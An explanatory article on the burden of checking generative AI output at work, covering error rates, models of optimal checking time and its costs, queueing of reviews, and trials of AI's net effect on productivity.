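# The burden of checking AI output at work, and who bears its cost

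## What does checking AI output involve, and why is it hard?

Generative AI systems produce text, code, spreadsheets and analysis, and many workers now start from an AI draft instead of a blank page. Some of the output is wrong, so somebody has to check whether it is right and fit for use. The *verification burden* is the time, attention and responsibility this checking takes. It may fall on the worker who asked for the draft, a colleague who reviews it, or the client, court or patient who receives it. The size of the burden and who carries it largely determine what an employer gains from AI and who bears the consequences when a mistake gets through.

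### From draft to signature

*Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Feigh, 2026) describes an executive assistant who uses AI tools to draft itineraries and briefings. The assistant has caught enough problems that she now sets aside time to check the drafts for inaccuracies and bias. Karen Feigh is a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated decision aids.

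Suppose this assistant asks an AI tool for a two-page briefing on a supplier before a contract meeting. A minute later she has a clean draft with about twenty factual statements, including the supplier's revenue, growth and headcount, the date the current contract ends, the finance director's name, and a line about a lawsuit.

She has to decide what to check. The draft doesn't show which statements are doubtful, so she chooses by consequence (a wrong expiry date would embarrass the executive in the room, but a wrong founding year would not), by ease of look-up, or by what strikes her as odd. Whether a look-up is worth the minutes it takes depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. She will notice an omission, such as the supplier's recent change of owner, only if she already knows about it. A figure can also be accurate but unusable because it covers the parent group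 or the wrong year. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, uses the same distinction. To pass, a spreadsheet must have correct final calculations and also follow the conventions that practitioners learn, with a limited allowance for violations. The top agents pass some of the tasks.

Next she checks the draft against a source that does not depend on it, such as the supplier's annual report or the signed contract. The annual report gives revenue of €40 million, but the draft has €46 million. Before she changes anything, she has to rule out an innocent explanation, such as one figure covering the calendar year and the other the financial year.

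This correction requires others. Revenue the year before was €38 million, so growth is 5 percent, not the 21 percent in the next line. The final recommendation, to press for a discount because the supplier is booming, now has little support. She has to check these passages again after rewriting them. If she asks the AI system to rewrite them, the whole paragraph is new output, and she has to recheck even the figures she had already confirmed.

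Finally, she signs off on the briefing and sends it under her own name. Signing off means she thinks she has checked it thoroughly enough, but it may still contain mistakes. A mistake that passes the check and reaches whoever uses the work is called an *escaped error*.

### Who is in a position to check

The person who prompted the AI knows the most about the draft, including what she asked for, what she left out, and which documents the system had to work from. But she also turned to AI to save time. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66 percent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure doesn't show how often they do this, but it does mean that recipients can't assume a draft has been checked just because someone passed it on.

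A colleague or reviewer usually sees the result without the prompt. The reviewer can bring knowledge of the subject, but organisations may lose that knowledge. Tate and Yang (2026), in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, warn that if expert reviewers resign, their replacements may be more junior colleagues who are readier to trust AI content and sign it off quickly. Tate and Yang argue that "a nominal human in the loop is not enough", and that organisations have to design oversight into the work and budget for it.

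The recipient, who is *downstream* (later in the chain of work), is last in line to check AI output. Lockey and Gillespie recount that Deloitte Australia apologised in October 2025 because an A$440,000 report it had prepared for the federal government contained multiple AI-generated errors. A client like this has paid for a finished product and has no particular reason to check the references. People now use the word *workslop* for AI-made work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking or fix the problems.

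An error takes more work to correct the further it travels. The assistant can fix the wrong revenue figure with a few edits before passing it on, but fixing it after the meeting takes a corrected briefing, an explanation, and perhaps a reopened negotiation. Each person in the chain may also assume that somebody else has checked the figure.

### Why checking is a different task from making

The assistant would probably remember and understand the briefing better if she had written it herself. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read, and other research that suggests the same is true of understanding. Someone who calculates that revenue grew 5 percent has to work with both years' figures, while someone who only reads the result does not.

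It is also hard to know when to stop checking. A writer generally knows when a piece is done, or good enough for its purpose, but a checker does not know whether an error exists, where it is or what form it takes. After an hour of finding nothing, she still cannot tell whether the draft is clean or she has missed a mistake.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Feigh compares checking AI output to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because it is easy to conclude that a rare threat is absent. If the comparison holds, as models improve and make fewer errors, checkers become more likely to miss each one that remains. The total number of missed errors may still fall, since there are fewer to begin with.

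AI output is also hard to check because it is fluent whether or not it is correct. According to research Feigh cites, people find easy-to-read material more credible and are more inclined to take it as true. Clumsy or vague prose in a human draft sometimes shows that the writer didn't understand the subject, but AI output offers much less of this kind of evidence. Feigh likens the job to supervising "an extraordinarily fast and polished intern" whose good and bad work sounds equally confident.

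Finding a mistake starts another round of correction and rechecking. Studies of how people handle AI suggestions found that people are less likely to make a fix the more work it needs. In the supplier briefing, that would mean correcting the revenue figure but leaving the advice based on it. Checking feels like wasted time when it turns up no mistakes. Feigh points to a study from two decades ago in which people gradually became less vigilant when working with automated decision systems that usually performed well.

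Showing checkers how the AI reached its answer doesn't always help them. In one study Feigh cites, the AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, where they needed it most. People also tend to see AI agents as either capable or incapable. Those who consider a system capable may *over-trust* it, meaning they underestimate how often its output is wrong and so check too little.

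Much of this evidence comes from memory experiments, baggage screening and older decision aids rather than generative AI. It gives good reason to expect that people will check AI drafts poorly, but it doesn't show how poorly. Measuring that requires experiments in which reviewers look for known errors in AI output.

### How often current models are wrong

How well AI performs depends heavily on the task. On Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the best model scored 88.56 percent as of 1 October 2026, so it got about one answer in nine wrong. GDP.pdf is a harder test, in which a model has to reason over long professional documents and meet detailed criteria for each task. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4 percent on it, in line with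 the highest results so far. The model scored 28.0 percent at a higher effort setting, where it spends more computation on each answer.

The same firm's test of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), lets a model decline to answer and penalises a wrong answer more than an abstention. The test also yields a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' page on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. This is a rate of guessing, so a model with a rate of 59 percent is not wrong on 59 percent of all questions.

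That was the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026, and the figure for GPT-6.2 Sol was 55 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Combined with the accuracy and net scores (correct minus wrong answers) from the same page, these rates imply roughly the following results per hundred questions.

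| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers of the three models, but it also gives over three times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Wrong answers are harder for users to spot than missing ones, so the model that gives more right answers may well need more checking.

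These figures are not error rates for ordinary office work, because the test allows no documents or web search and its designers kept only questions that leading models find hard. An assistant who gives the system the supplier's annual report can expect fewer errors. But models' tendency to answer even when they don't know still matters. Artificial Analysis (2025) says this tendency arises because most tests reward right answers and don't penalize wrong ones, which gives developers a reason to build models that attempt every question.

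Even a high average accuracy on the right kind of task can mislead a checker, because it applies to a single answer and a piece of work contains many. If each of the twenty statements in the briefing has a 97 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty are right is about 54 percent (0.97 to the twentieth power).

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably 18 models answer questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions are grouped in families of four closely related versions, and each model answered every question six times. The top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four versions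 four times. The top five averaged 85.8 percent on this measure, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2 percent on a single try to 63.0 percent. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed and gave the models no tools. Human raters, also without tools, got 90.8 percent of the original questions right.

The pattern of AI failures matters as much to a checker as their number. Among the twelve best models, in 61 to 85 percent of the families with any failure, all the wrong answers fell on one version, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Three correct lines in a table are therefore weak evidence that the fourth is correct. Asking the system again helps only in part, because roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. In about 40 percent of the failed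 cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which is hard to spot by eye. That share comes from an AI judge that sorted the errors, and a second AI judge put it at 32 percent. Most wrong answers came without any warning. Explicit doubt appeared in 39 percent of the failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's.

A checker's own sense of what is difficult is little help in choosing what to check. Kelly and colleagues found that people did best on questions about images and worst on arithmetic, rule-following and reasoning, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on images. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes AI ability as a jagged frontier and notes that, in earlier tests, language models stated high confidence whether or not they were right. The assistant might reasonably double-check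 a growth calculation and trust a figure that the system read off a chart, but with current models she would do better to do the reverse.

### Responsibility without authority

Supervising machines was a problem before generative AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them, and discussed the classic arrangement in which the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods imagined a computer consultant that prompts the user for data and then offers a solution, which is usually correct. The user's role is to supply the data and filter out the bad solutions.

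The user also answers for the outcome. In principle the user can overrule the machine, but Woods doubted that this authority exists in practice, because the user can realistically only accept or reject the machine's solution. Woods called this a responsibility-authority double bind. Some users will always reject the machine's output, finding or inventing reasons to consider it unreliable. Others will give up their responsibility and always accept the output, because the consequences of wrongly overriding the machine would be too serious for them. Woods contrasted this with referral to a human specialist, where people generally hand over authority and responsibility together.

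A user can check an answer by solving the problem independently and comparing the two results, but Woods pointed out that this duplicates the work. He quotes an engineer who described software that laid out most of a circuit but left five wires undone. The designer did not know why the program had placed anything where it did, and so had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

Feigh applies the double bind to generative AI and describes the verification burden as the effort to regain authority over work partly handed to a system. The bind is less severe for a drafted briefing than for Woods's consultant, because the assistant checking it can keep the structure, cut a paragraph and replace a number. It gets worse when the output is harder to take apart, as with a long program or a financial model, and when there is less time to do so. Woods's remedy was to treat the machine's output as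 evidence for a decision that the person still makes.

That remedy depends on the person being free to set the evidence aside, and employers vary in how much of this freedom they allow. A *mandate* is an employer's demand that staff use AI. In the mildest form, the employer says it expects staff to use AI but doesn't penalize those who work without it. Stricter employers set targets or quotas, such as a minimum share of tasks or a minimum amount of use each week, and the strictest threaten to dismiss workers who decline to use AI. Under a stated expectation, the assistant who cannot verify a draft in time can still write the supplier briefing herself. If she has a quota, doing so counts against her. If she faces dismissal, she may have no choice but to use AI, and the briefing still goes out under her name.

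## When is checking worth what it costs?

The assistant with the supplier briefing could check it for two minutes or for an hour. The longer she looks, the more mistakes she catches, but she finds fewer in each extra minute than in the one before. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a small mathematical model of when to stop. Lijo, an independent researcher, takes the mathematics from classical search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. Lijo has tested parts of the model on AI reviewers but not on people.

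### How long to look

Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, a worker who searches steadily takes κ (kappa) minutes to find it on average. The chance that she has found it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is 5 minutes, a five-minute check catches 63 percent of errors, ten minutes catch 86 percent and fifteen catch 95 percent.

An error she finds costs R minutes to repair. An error she misses costs c minutes downstream, so finding it saves c − R. At the start of the search, each minute has a q/κ chance of turning up the error, which makes that minute worth q(c − R)/κ minutes. This is more than the minute it costs only if the error rate is above a threshold:

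threshold = κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to sort out if no one catches it. Checking therefore takes more time than it saves if the AI is wrong less than 5/590 of the time, or about 0.85 percent.

Above the threshold, the worker should go on until the chance that the draft still contains an error she has missed has fallen to 0.85 percent. The best checking time is therefore

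V = κ × ln(q / threshold)

At an error rate of 10 percent, checking takes about 12 minutes, and at 1 percent it takes under one minute. In both cases, 0.85 percent of drafts go out with an error. A more accurate AI system saves checking time, but the finished work has no fewer errors until the system's error rate drops below the threshold. Lijo points out that faster checking does improve quality, because it lowers the threshold. Higher stakes also lower it.

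These results assume that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that a repaired draft is sound, and that the worker never raises a false alarm. They also assume that she decides in advance how long to check, choosing the time that minimises total expected minutes, including those other people lose to an escaped error.

The supplier briefing doesn't fit some of these assumptions, since one wrong figure there made others wrong and the correction itself needed checking. Rare errors are also easier to miss, so κ probably rises as the AI improves, but Lijo holds it constant. If so, the model understates how many errors get past someone checking a very accurate system.

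Lijo also tried other search curves. With those curves, the logarithmic rule for checking time failed and the share of errors that escaped checking was no longer constant, so the exact minutes are best read as illustrations.

### Why over-trust looks fast

For any search curve, a worker who over-trusts the AI will appear faster and let more errors through. Suppose the true error rate is 10 percent and the assistant believes it is 1 percent. She checks for less than a minute instead of twelve, and about 8.5 percent of her drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85 percent. Her recorded time, including repairs, falls by about 12 minutes per draft. But when the downstream burden is included, the total is about 52 minutes per draft instead of 18.

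Lijo's formula for the loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m), where m is the factor by which she underestimates the error rate. (It applies if the true rate is more than m times the threshold.) With κ at 5 minutes and m at 10, the loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. A manager who sees only the recorded time would conclude that the over-trusting assistant is more productive.

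An employer can judge whether a time saving is worthwhile without using this model. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the extra escaped errors per task to get a *break-even defect cost*. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks breaks even at 18/0.03, or 600 minutes per error. It is worth using only if an escaped error costs less than that. The over-trusting assistant saves 12 minutes per draft but lets through 7.6 more errors per hundred drafts, so her shortcut breaks even at about 160 minutes per error, far below the 600 minutes that an error costs in the example. To calculate this for a real team, someone has to audit finished work done with and without AI, without knowing which is which.

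### When the worker pays only part of the cost

In Lijo's model, the worker counts the whole downstream cost as her own, but in practice much of it falls on a colleague or client. The calculation below, which is not in Lijo's paper, keeps his formulas and numbers but has the worker bear only a tenth of that cost, 60 minutes instead of 600.

Her threshold is now 5/(60 − 10), or 10 percent. At an error rate of 10 percent she stops checking. On average, an unchecked draft takes up 6 minutes of her time, while the 12-minute check would take up nearly 14 once repairs and occasional missed errors are included. For everyone combined, the unchecked draft takes up 60 minutes and the checked one about 18.

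| AI error rate | Worker bears full cost: minutes checking | Escaped errors per 100 drafts | Total minutes per draft | Worker bears a tenth: minutes checking | Escaped errors per 100 drafts | Total minutes per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85 | 25.8 | 5.5 | 10 | 67.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85 | 18.3 | 0 | 10 | 60.0 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85 | 5.9 | 0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

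The totals include checking, repair and downstream time, whoever spends it. Splitting the downstream time between the worker and others does the most harm when the AI is often wrong, and makes almost no difference at an error rate of 1 percent. If the worker's share falls below a fortieth, she would not check even a draft she knew to be wrong, because the error would take at most 15 minutes of her own time downstream, no more than finding and repairing it would.

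In this example she knows the AI's error rate exactly, so she is not over-trusting it. Training her to be more sceptical would not lead her to check more, but bearing a larger share of the downstream cost or having an easier way to check would.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which the worker can also do the task by hand. She chooses how much to hand over to AI and how hard to check it, and she and her institution value success and failure differently. In one illustration, the worker gets a task right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so if she hands the task over unchecked, she loses an average of 1.4 units from the lower accuracy and the institution loses 2.6. She also saves the effort of doing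 the task, which is at most 5 units, but the institution values that saving at only 30 percent, or at most 1.5 units. She is therefore better off handing the task over unchecked than doing it herself whenever it would take her more than 1.4 units of effort, while the institution is always worse off.

In this model the worker's payoff rises or falls in proportion to how much she delegates, so she does best by delegating everything or nothing. Huang and colleagues show that, as a result, two workers with almost the same ability to check can make opposite choices. They also find that better AI can lower the quality of some workers' output by leading them to delegate too much. A sudden jump in delegation follows from the incentives alone, though a manager could easily attribute it to carelessness.

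### How many clean drafts justify skipping the check

If the AI's error rate is below the threshold, the assistant shouldn't check at all. To know whether it is, she has to estimate the rate from drafts that someone has checked thoroughly. If k drafts in a row turn out clean, she can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k. She therefore needs about 3 divided by the threshold clean drafts in a row, which in Lijo's example means 352 drafts of the same kind of work. At 12 minutes each, checking them would take about 70 hours, and probably longer, since any error she missed would make a faulty draft count as clean.

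Even a system accurate enough to go unchecked will often fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 percent has only about a 17 percent chance of producing 352 error-free drafts in a row, and one error raises the number of drafts needed to about 560. The result also applies only to the system and kind of task tested, so a team that switches to a new model has reason to start the count again.

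With a higher threshold, it takes fewer clean drafts to justify stopping the checks. A worker who bears a tenth of the downstream cost needs only 29, so she and her client could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same record.

### When drafts queue for a reviewer

In many teams, drafts from several people wait for the same few reviewers. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model such a team as a queue. Tasks arrive at random, and the team handles them one at a time. The average wait before anyone starts on a task follows from a standard result in queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

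wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × m

Here m is the average human time per task, including *rework* (correcting or redoing work after it was thought finished). The share of time the team is busy is ρ (rho), which equals the number of tasks arriving per hour times m. Variability, v, is the variance of task times divided by the square of their average. It lengthens the wait because long tasks take up more of the day than short ones, so a new task is more likely to arrive during a long one.

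Bartolucci and Vivo compare two ways of working. By hand, a task takes an hour on average with little variation (v = 0.10). With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, and 15 percent of the drafts later come back with an error that takes a further 2 hours 20 minutes to fix on average. The average falls to 51 minutes, but v rises to 1.25. The formula then gives these waits:

| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI |
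|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.7 | 77 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 0.9 | 297 minutes | 187 minutes |

AI lengthens the wait when arrivals are below about 0.76 an hour. Above that rate, AI shortens the wait, because a team working by hand is so close to its limit that any cut in average time matters more than the added variability.

In this example, at 0.5 tasks an hour, a task takes about 93 minutes from arrival to completion with or without AI, because nine extra minutes of waiting cancel out the nine minutes saved on handling. The reviewer still has more free time, but whoever is waiting gets the finished task no sooner. If AI saved less time per task, or if repairs were rarer but larger, tasks would take longer with AI than without it.

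If tasks arrive faster than the team can handle them by hand, the queue grows without limit. AI can then help only if review plus expected rework takes less time than doing the task by hand, and if the team uses AI for enough of the tasks. With 1.1 tasks arriving per hour and the same task times, the team would have to use AI for at least 61 percent of the tasks. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that an organisation can easily misjudge this if people outside the team it measures do the rework. In their example, if customers or another department made all the repairs, the team's average would appear to be 30 minutes instead of 51.

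A long queue also changes how carefully people check. Each minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays every task behind it, so her time becomes more expensive as the queue grows. Bartolucci and Vivo find that she should review a draft only if its risk of error exceeds

θ / (κK)

where θ (theta) is the cost of her time, K is the loss from an escaped error and κ is her rate of finding errors. (Lijo uses the same letter for the average time to find one.) This is close to Lijo's threshold, except that it rises with congestion. In one simulation, the researchers made risky drafts more common, which lengthened the queue, and the threshold rose from about 11 to 33 percent. Drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong went through unread.

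The task times and error rates in these examples are illustrative, and the model has a single pool of reviewers with a fixed capacity. Real work tends to arrive in bursts, such as around deadlines, which would make the waits longer.

### Who earns more when checking is scarce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to the whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. In the simplest version of their model, it is the difficulty of the task divided by the available computing power, so doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost to verify is

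wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good, which may be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. It counts as a cost because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until then. Experience lowers this cost because an expert can often judge the outcome early. More computing power alone doesn't reduce any of the three quantities, so the cost to automate falls faster than the cost to verify.

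A firm automates a task when the AI costs less than a worker, and verifies the result when checking costs less than it is willing to spend on safety. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms have reason to deploy AI there anyway because, as in the tenth-share calculation, each bears only part of the harm when something goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checking produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that its competitors can use for free, so every firm has a reason to check too little.

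They call the resulting harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the faulty work looks like valid output until the errors surface. Its size is

(1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × amount of AI work

where alignment is how closely the AI's work follows what people intended, from 0 to 1. Take some invented numbers. If there are 100 units of AI work, 60 of them verified, and alignment is 0.9, the faulty work comes to 4 units. If the amount of AI work doubles and people can still verify only 60 units, the verified share falls to 30 percent and the faulty work rises to 14 units. AI work has doubled, and the harm has more than tripled.

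The same imbalance affects who earns what. Catalini and colleagues predict that pay for any task with a measurable result will fall toward the cost of computing, however much education the task used to require. Income would then move to people who can verify AI work and to firms that can underwrite it, guaranteeing the result and paying if it is wrong. These firms would sell insured outcomes instead of software. They would need large reserves and good records of past failures, so a few might dominate the market.

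Expert verifiers could be in such demand that their pay rises faster than their speed. If an expert checks twice as fast as a colleague but is paid three times as much, each check is 50 percent more expensive, and employers who face little liability would not hire one. The experts' advantage may not last. Their corrections become training data for the systems they supervise, and automating entry-level work reduces the supply of future experts.

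All this is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues only sketch the income predictions, leaving the full formal treatment to a later version. The predictions also depend heavily on the assumption that people's capacity to verify grows slowly.

### Can checking get much cheaper?

Catalini and colleagues build part of that assumption into their definitions. They count a check as execution rather than verification once people can turn it into something measurable, such as an automatic test of code. The checks that still count as verification are therefore expensive more or less by definition. The practical question is how much of the checking people do now could move to machines.

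Software offers the strongest evidence that much more checking could become feasible. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, and it used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

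Nobody has to read those lines, because a proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). Catalini and colleagues warn that when AI is used to check AI, two similar systems may share blind spots. A proof checker avoids this danger because it follows fixed logical rules, whereas a second language model may accept the first one's plausible mistake.

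People still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a formal verification company, describe in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) how an Anthropic engineer used a few short prompts to have Claude formalise some of their company's code, and got 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. They argue that a run like this finds bugs very effectively but can't establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model and specification that someone wrote down. If the specification omits a requirement, the proof will succeed even though the program is wrong.

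There is less evidence outside software. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured what it costs an AI agent to fact-check articles written by AI. For the cheapest writing models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and over 20 cents to check, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. Web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the checking cost on average. This fits the claim that checking lags behind writing, but 20 cents is still a small fraction of what a professional's time would cost for the same job. If the machine's verdict is accurate, the lag matters much less when both costs are trivial.

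Even a moderate reduction in human checking time would matter. In Lijo's example with a 10 percent error rate, halving the AI's error rate cuts the total cost of a draft from 18 to 14 minutes and leaves the share of escaped errors unchanged. Halving the time it takes to find an error cuts the total to 11 minutes and halves the share of escaped errors. For the worker who bears a tenth of the cost, it also lowers the threshold for checking from 10 to 5 percent, so she starts checking again for about two minutes and the total falls from 60 minutes to 32.

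Making a document easier to check saves more work when many people use it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this point about research papers, where the author structures an argument once but every reader or reviewer who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. In the supplier briefing, a link from each figure to the right page of the annual report would save every later reader from searching for it.

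Links and proofs help people check AI output when there is something definite to compare it with. Software could match a revenue figure against the annual report in seconds. But an executive will know whether it was wise to press a supplier for a discount only after the negotiation, and has to rely on someone's judgment until then.

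## Does AI still save time once checking is counted?

*Net time saved* is the time AI saves minus the time spent prompting, waiting, checking and correcting. Researchers' findings range from tasks finished 100 times faster to tasks that take a fifth longer, and much of the difference comes from when they stop timing. Some stop when the AI delivers a draft. Others stop when the worker has checked the draft and handed over the result, and a few look at what finally reaches users, such as a released app. Most studies leave out any time that reviewers and clients may spend on the work after the handover.

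### From 100 times faster to 1.12 times

GDPval (2025) is OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from professional jobs. When OpenAI announced it, it said that leading models could do these tasks about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo, whose model of checking appeared in the previous section, shows that this figure counts only the time the model takes to write a draft, before anyone has read it. On the tasks behind the calculation, an expert needs 404 minutes on average and GPT-5 needs about 4.5, which makes GPT-5 about 90 times faster.

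The GDPval paper also calculates the time saved when an expert reviews the AI's draft and redoes the task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough. Reviewing takes 109 minutes. Graders rated GPT-5's work better than the expert's own 39 percent of the time, so the calculation treats the other 61 percent as failures. The average task then takes 4.5 minutes for the draft, 109 for the review and 0.61 × 404 for redoing failed work, or about 360 minutes in total, which is 1.12 times faster than without AI. If the expert instead keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one is good enough, she needs about 2.6 drafts and 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times faster.

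The same arithmetic gives the speed-up for a model with any success rate. These figures use GDPval's times and change only the share of drafts that the expert accepts:

| Share of drafts accepted | One draft, then redo by hand | New drafts until one is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.12× | 1.39× |
| 60% | 1.47× | 2.14× |
| 80% | 2.08× | 2.85× |
| 100% | 3.56× | 3.56× |

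If the expert accepts fewer than 28 percent of the drafts, AI slows her down. Even if she accepts all of them, she is only 3.56 times faster, because she still has to review each one. A perfect model that answered instantly would raise that to 3.7 times, and only quicker reviewing could raise it further.

Lijo thinks the paper's figures for GPT-5 may be too low, because many unsatisfactory drafts need a repair rather than a full redo, and an expert might well accept a draft no better than her own work. Without the paper's contrary assumptions, the data show only that one round of drafting and review makes the expert between 1.12 and 3.56 times faster. The 109 minutes is how long graders took, and a reviewer might be quicker or slower. Neither end of the range accounts for mistakes the reviewer misses.

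GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models probably produce acceptable drafts more often, but their work still needs review. Hong tested six current models on real work tasks at the research group Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

GDPval's speed-ups come from a calculation. Researchers can measure AI's effect on working time with a *randomised trial*, which assigns people or tasks to AI or no AI by chance so that differences can be attributed to AI. The best-known such trial comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average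 of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025.

Developers recorded the time they spent on a change until they submitted it as a *pull request*, a proposed change to a shared project that others review before it is accepted. This included time spent checking and correcting the AI's code. They also recorded any time they spent on fixes after the review, but not the reviewer's time.

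Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24 percent, and afterwards they still estimated that it had saved 20 percent. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of 39 and 38 percent.

The researchers also labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings of their work, about every ten seconds. In 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI, developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and about 4 percent waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Sometimes they read, tested and edited a suggestion before rejecting it, and one developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code by hand. Three-quarters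 said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes to its code.

Reviewing AI output doesn't fully account for the slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, and reviewing takes 9 percent of the time with AI, that is about 11 minutes, so removing all the reviewing would still leave the AI version 8 minutes slower. The 9 percent probably leaves out some checking, though, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately. The developers also used AI too much because they overrated it, and the AI didn't have access to the unwritten reasons behind old parts of the code.

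AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they already knew well. A developer who knows the code well can often write a fix about as quickly as she can explain it to an AI system and read the answer, while someone new to the code would save hours of searching. One developer who had never used a certain programming feature thought AI had saved him three hours. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

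The projects also had high standards. The developers knew that a reviewer would reject poor code, and all of them said they only submit high-quality pull requests. The 19 percent figure therefore measures AI use by people who check carefully. After review, they spent an average of 15 minutes fixing work done with AI and 9 minutes fixing work done without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

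### How much slower, and on how many tasks

Lijo reanalysed METR's published data and found that AI raised total hours by 24 percent, while METR's 19 percent slowdown describes the typical task. One measure can rise while the other falls. Suppose AI turns a 10-minute task into a 20-minute one and a 200-minute task into a 150-minute one. By METR's kind of average, the typical task takes 22 percent longer, but the total falls from 210 minutes to 170, a saving of 19 percent. A manager who pays for hours needs the total, while the typical-task figure better indicates how often AI slows work down.

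The raw data show an even larger slowdown of 34 percent in total hours. By chance, the developers had forecast that the tasks in the AI group would take longer even without AI, and the 19 and 24 percent figures are both adjusted for this.

With only 16 developers, the margin of error also depends on the statistical method. Lijo used one designed for small groups and got an interval from just below zero to 42 percent for the typical task, which doesn't quite rule out that AI had no effect on time.

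The trial provides even less evidence about how often AI helped. Developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. The results are consistent with AI speeding up 3 percent of the tasks, but also with it speeding up 82 percent. The 19 percent average slowdown could therefore come from small losses on almost every task, or from modest gains on most tasks and large losses on a few.

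### Newer tools, and developers who won't work without them

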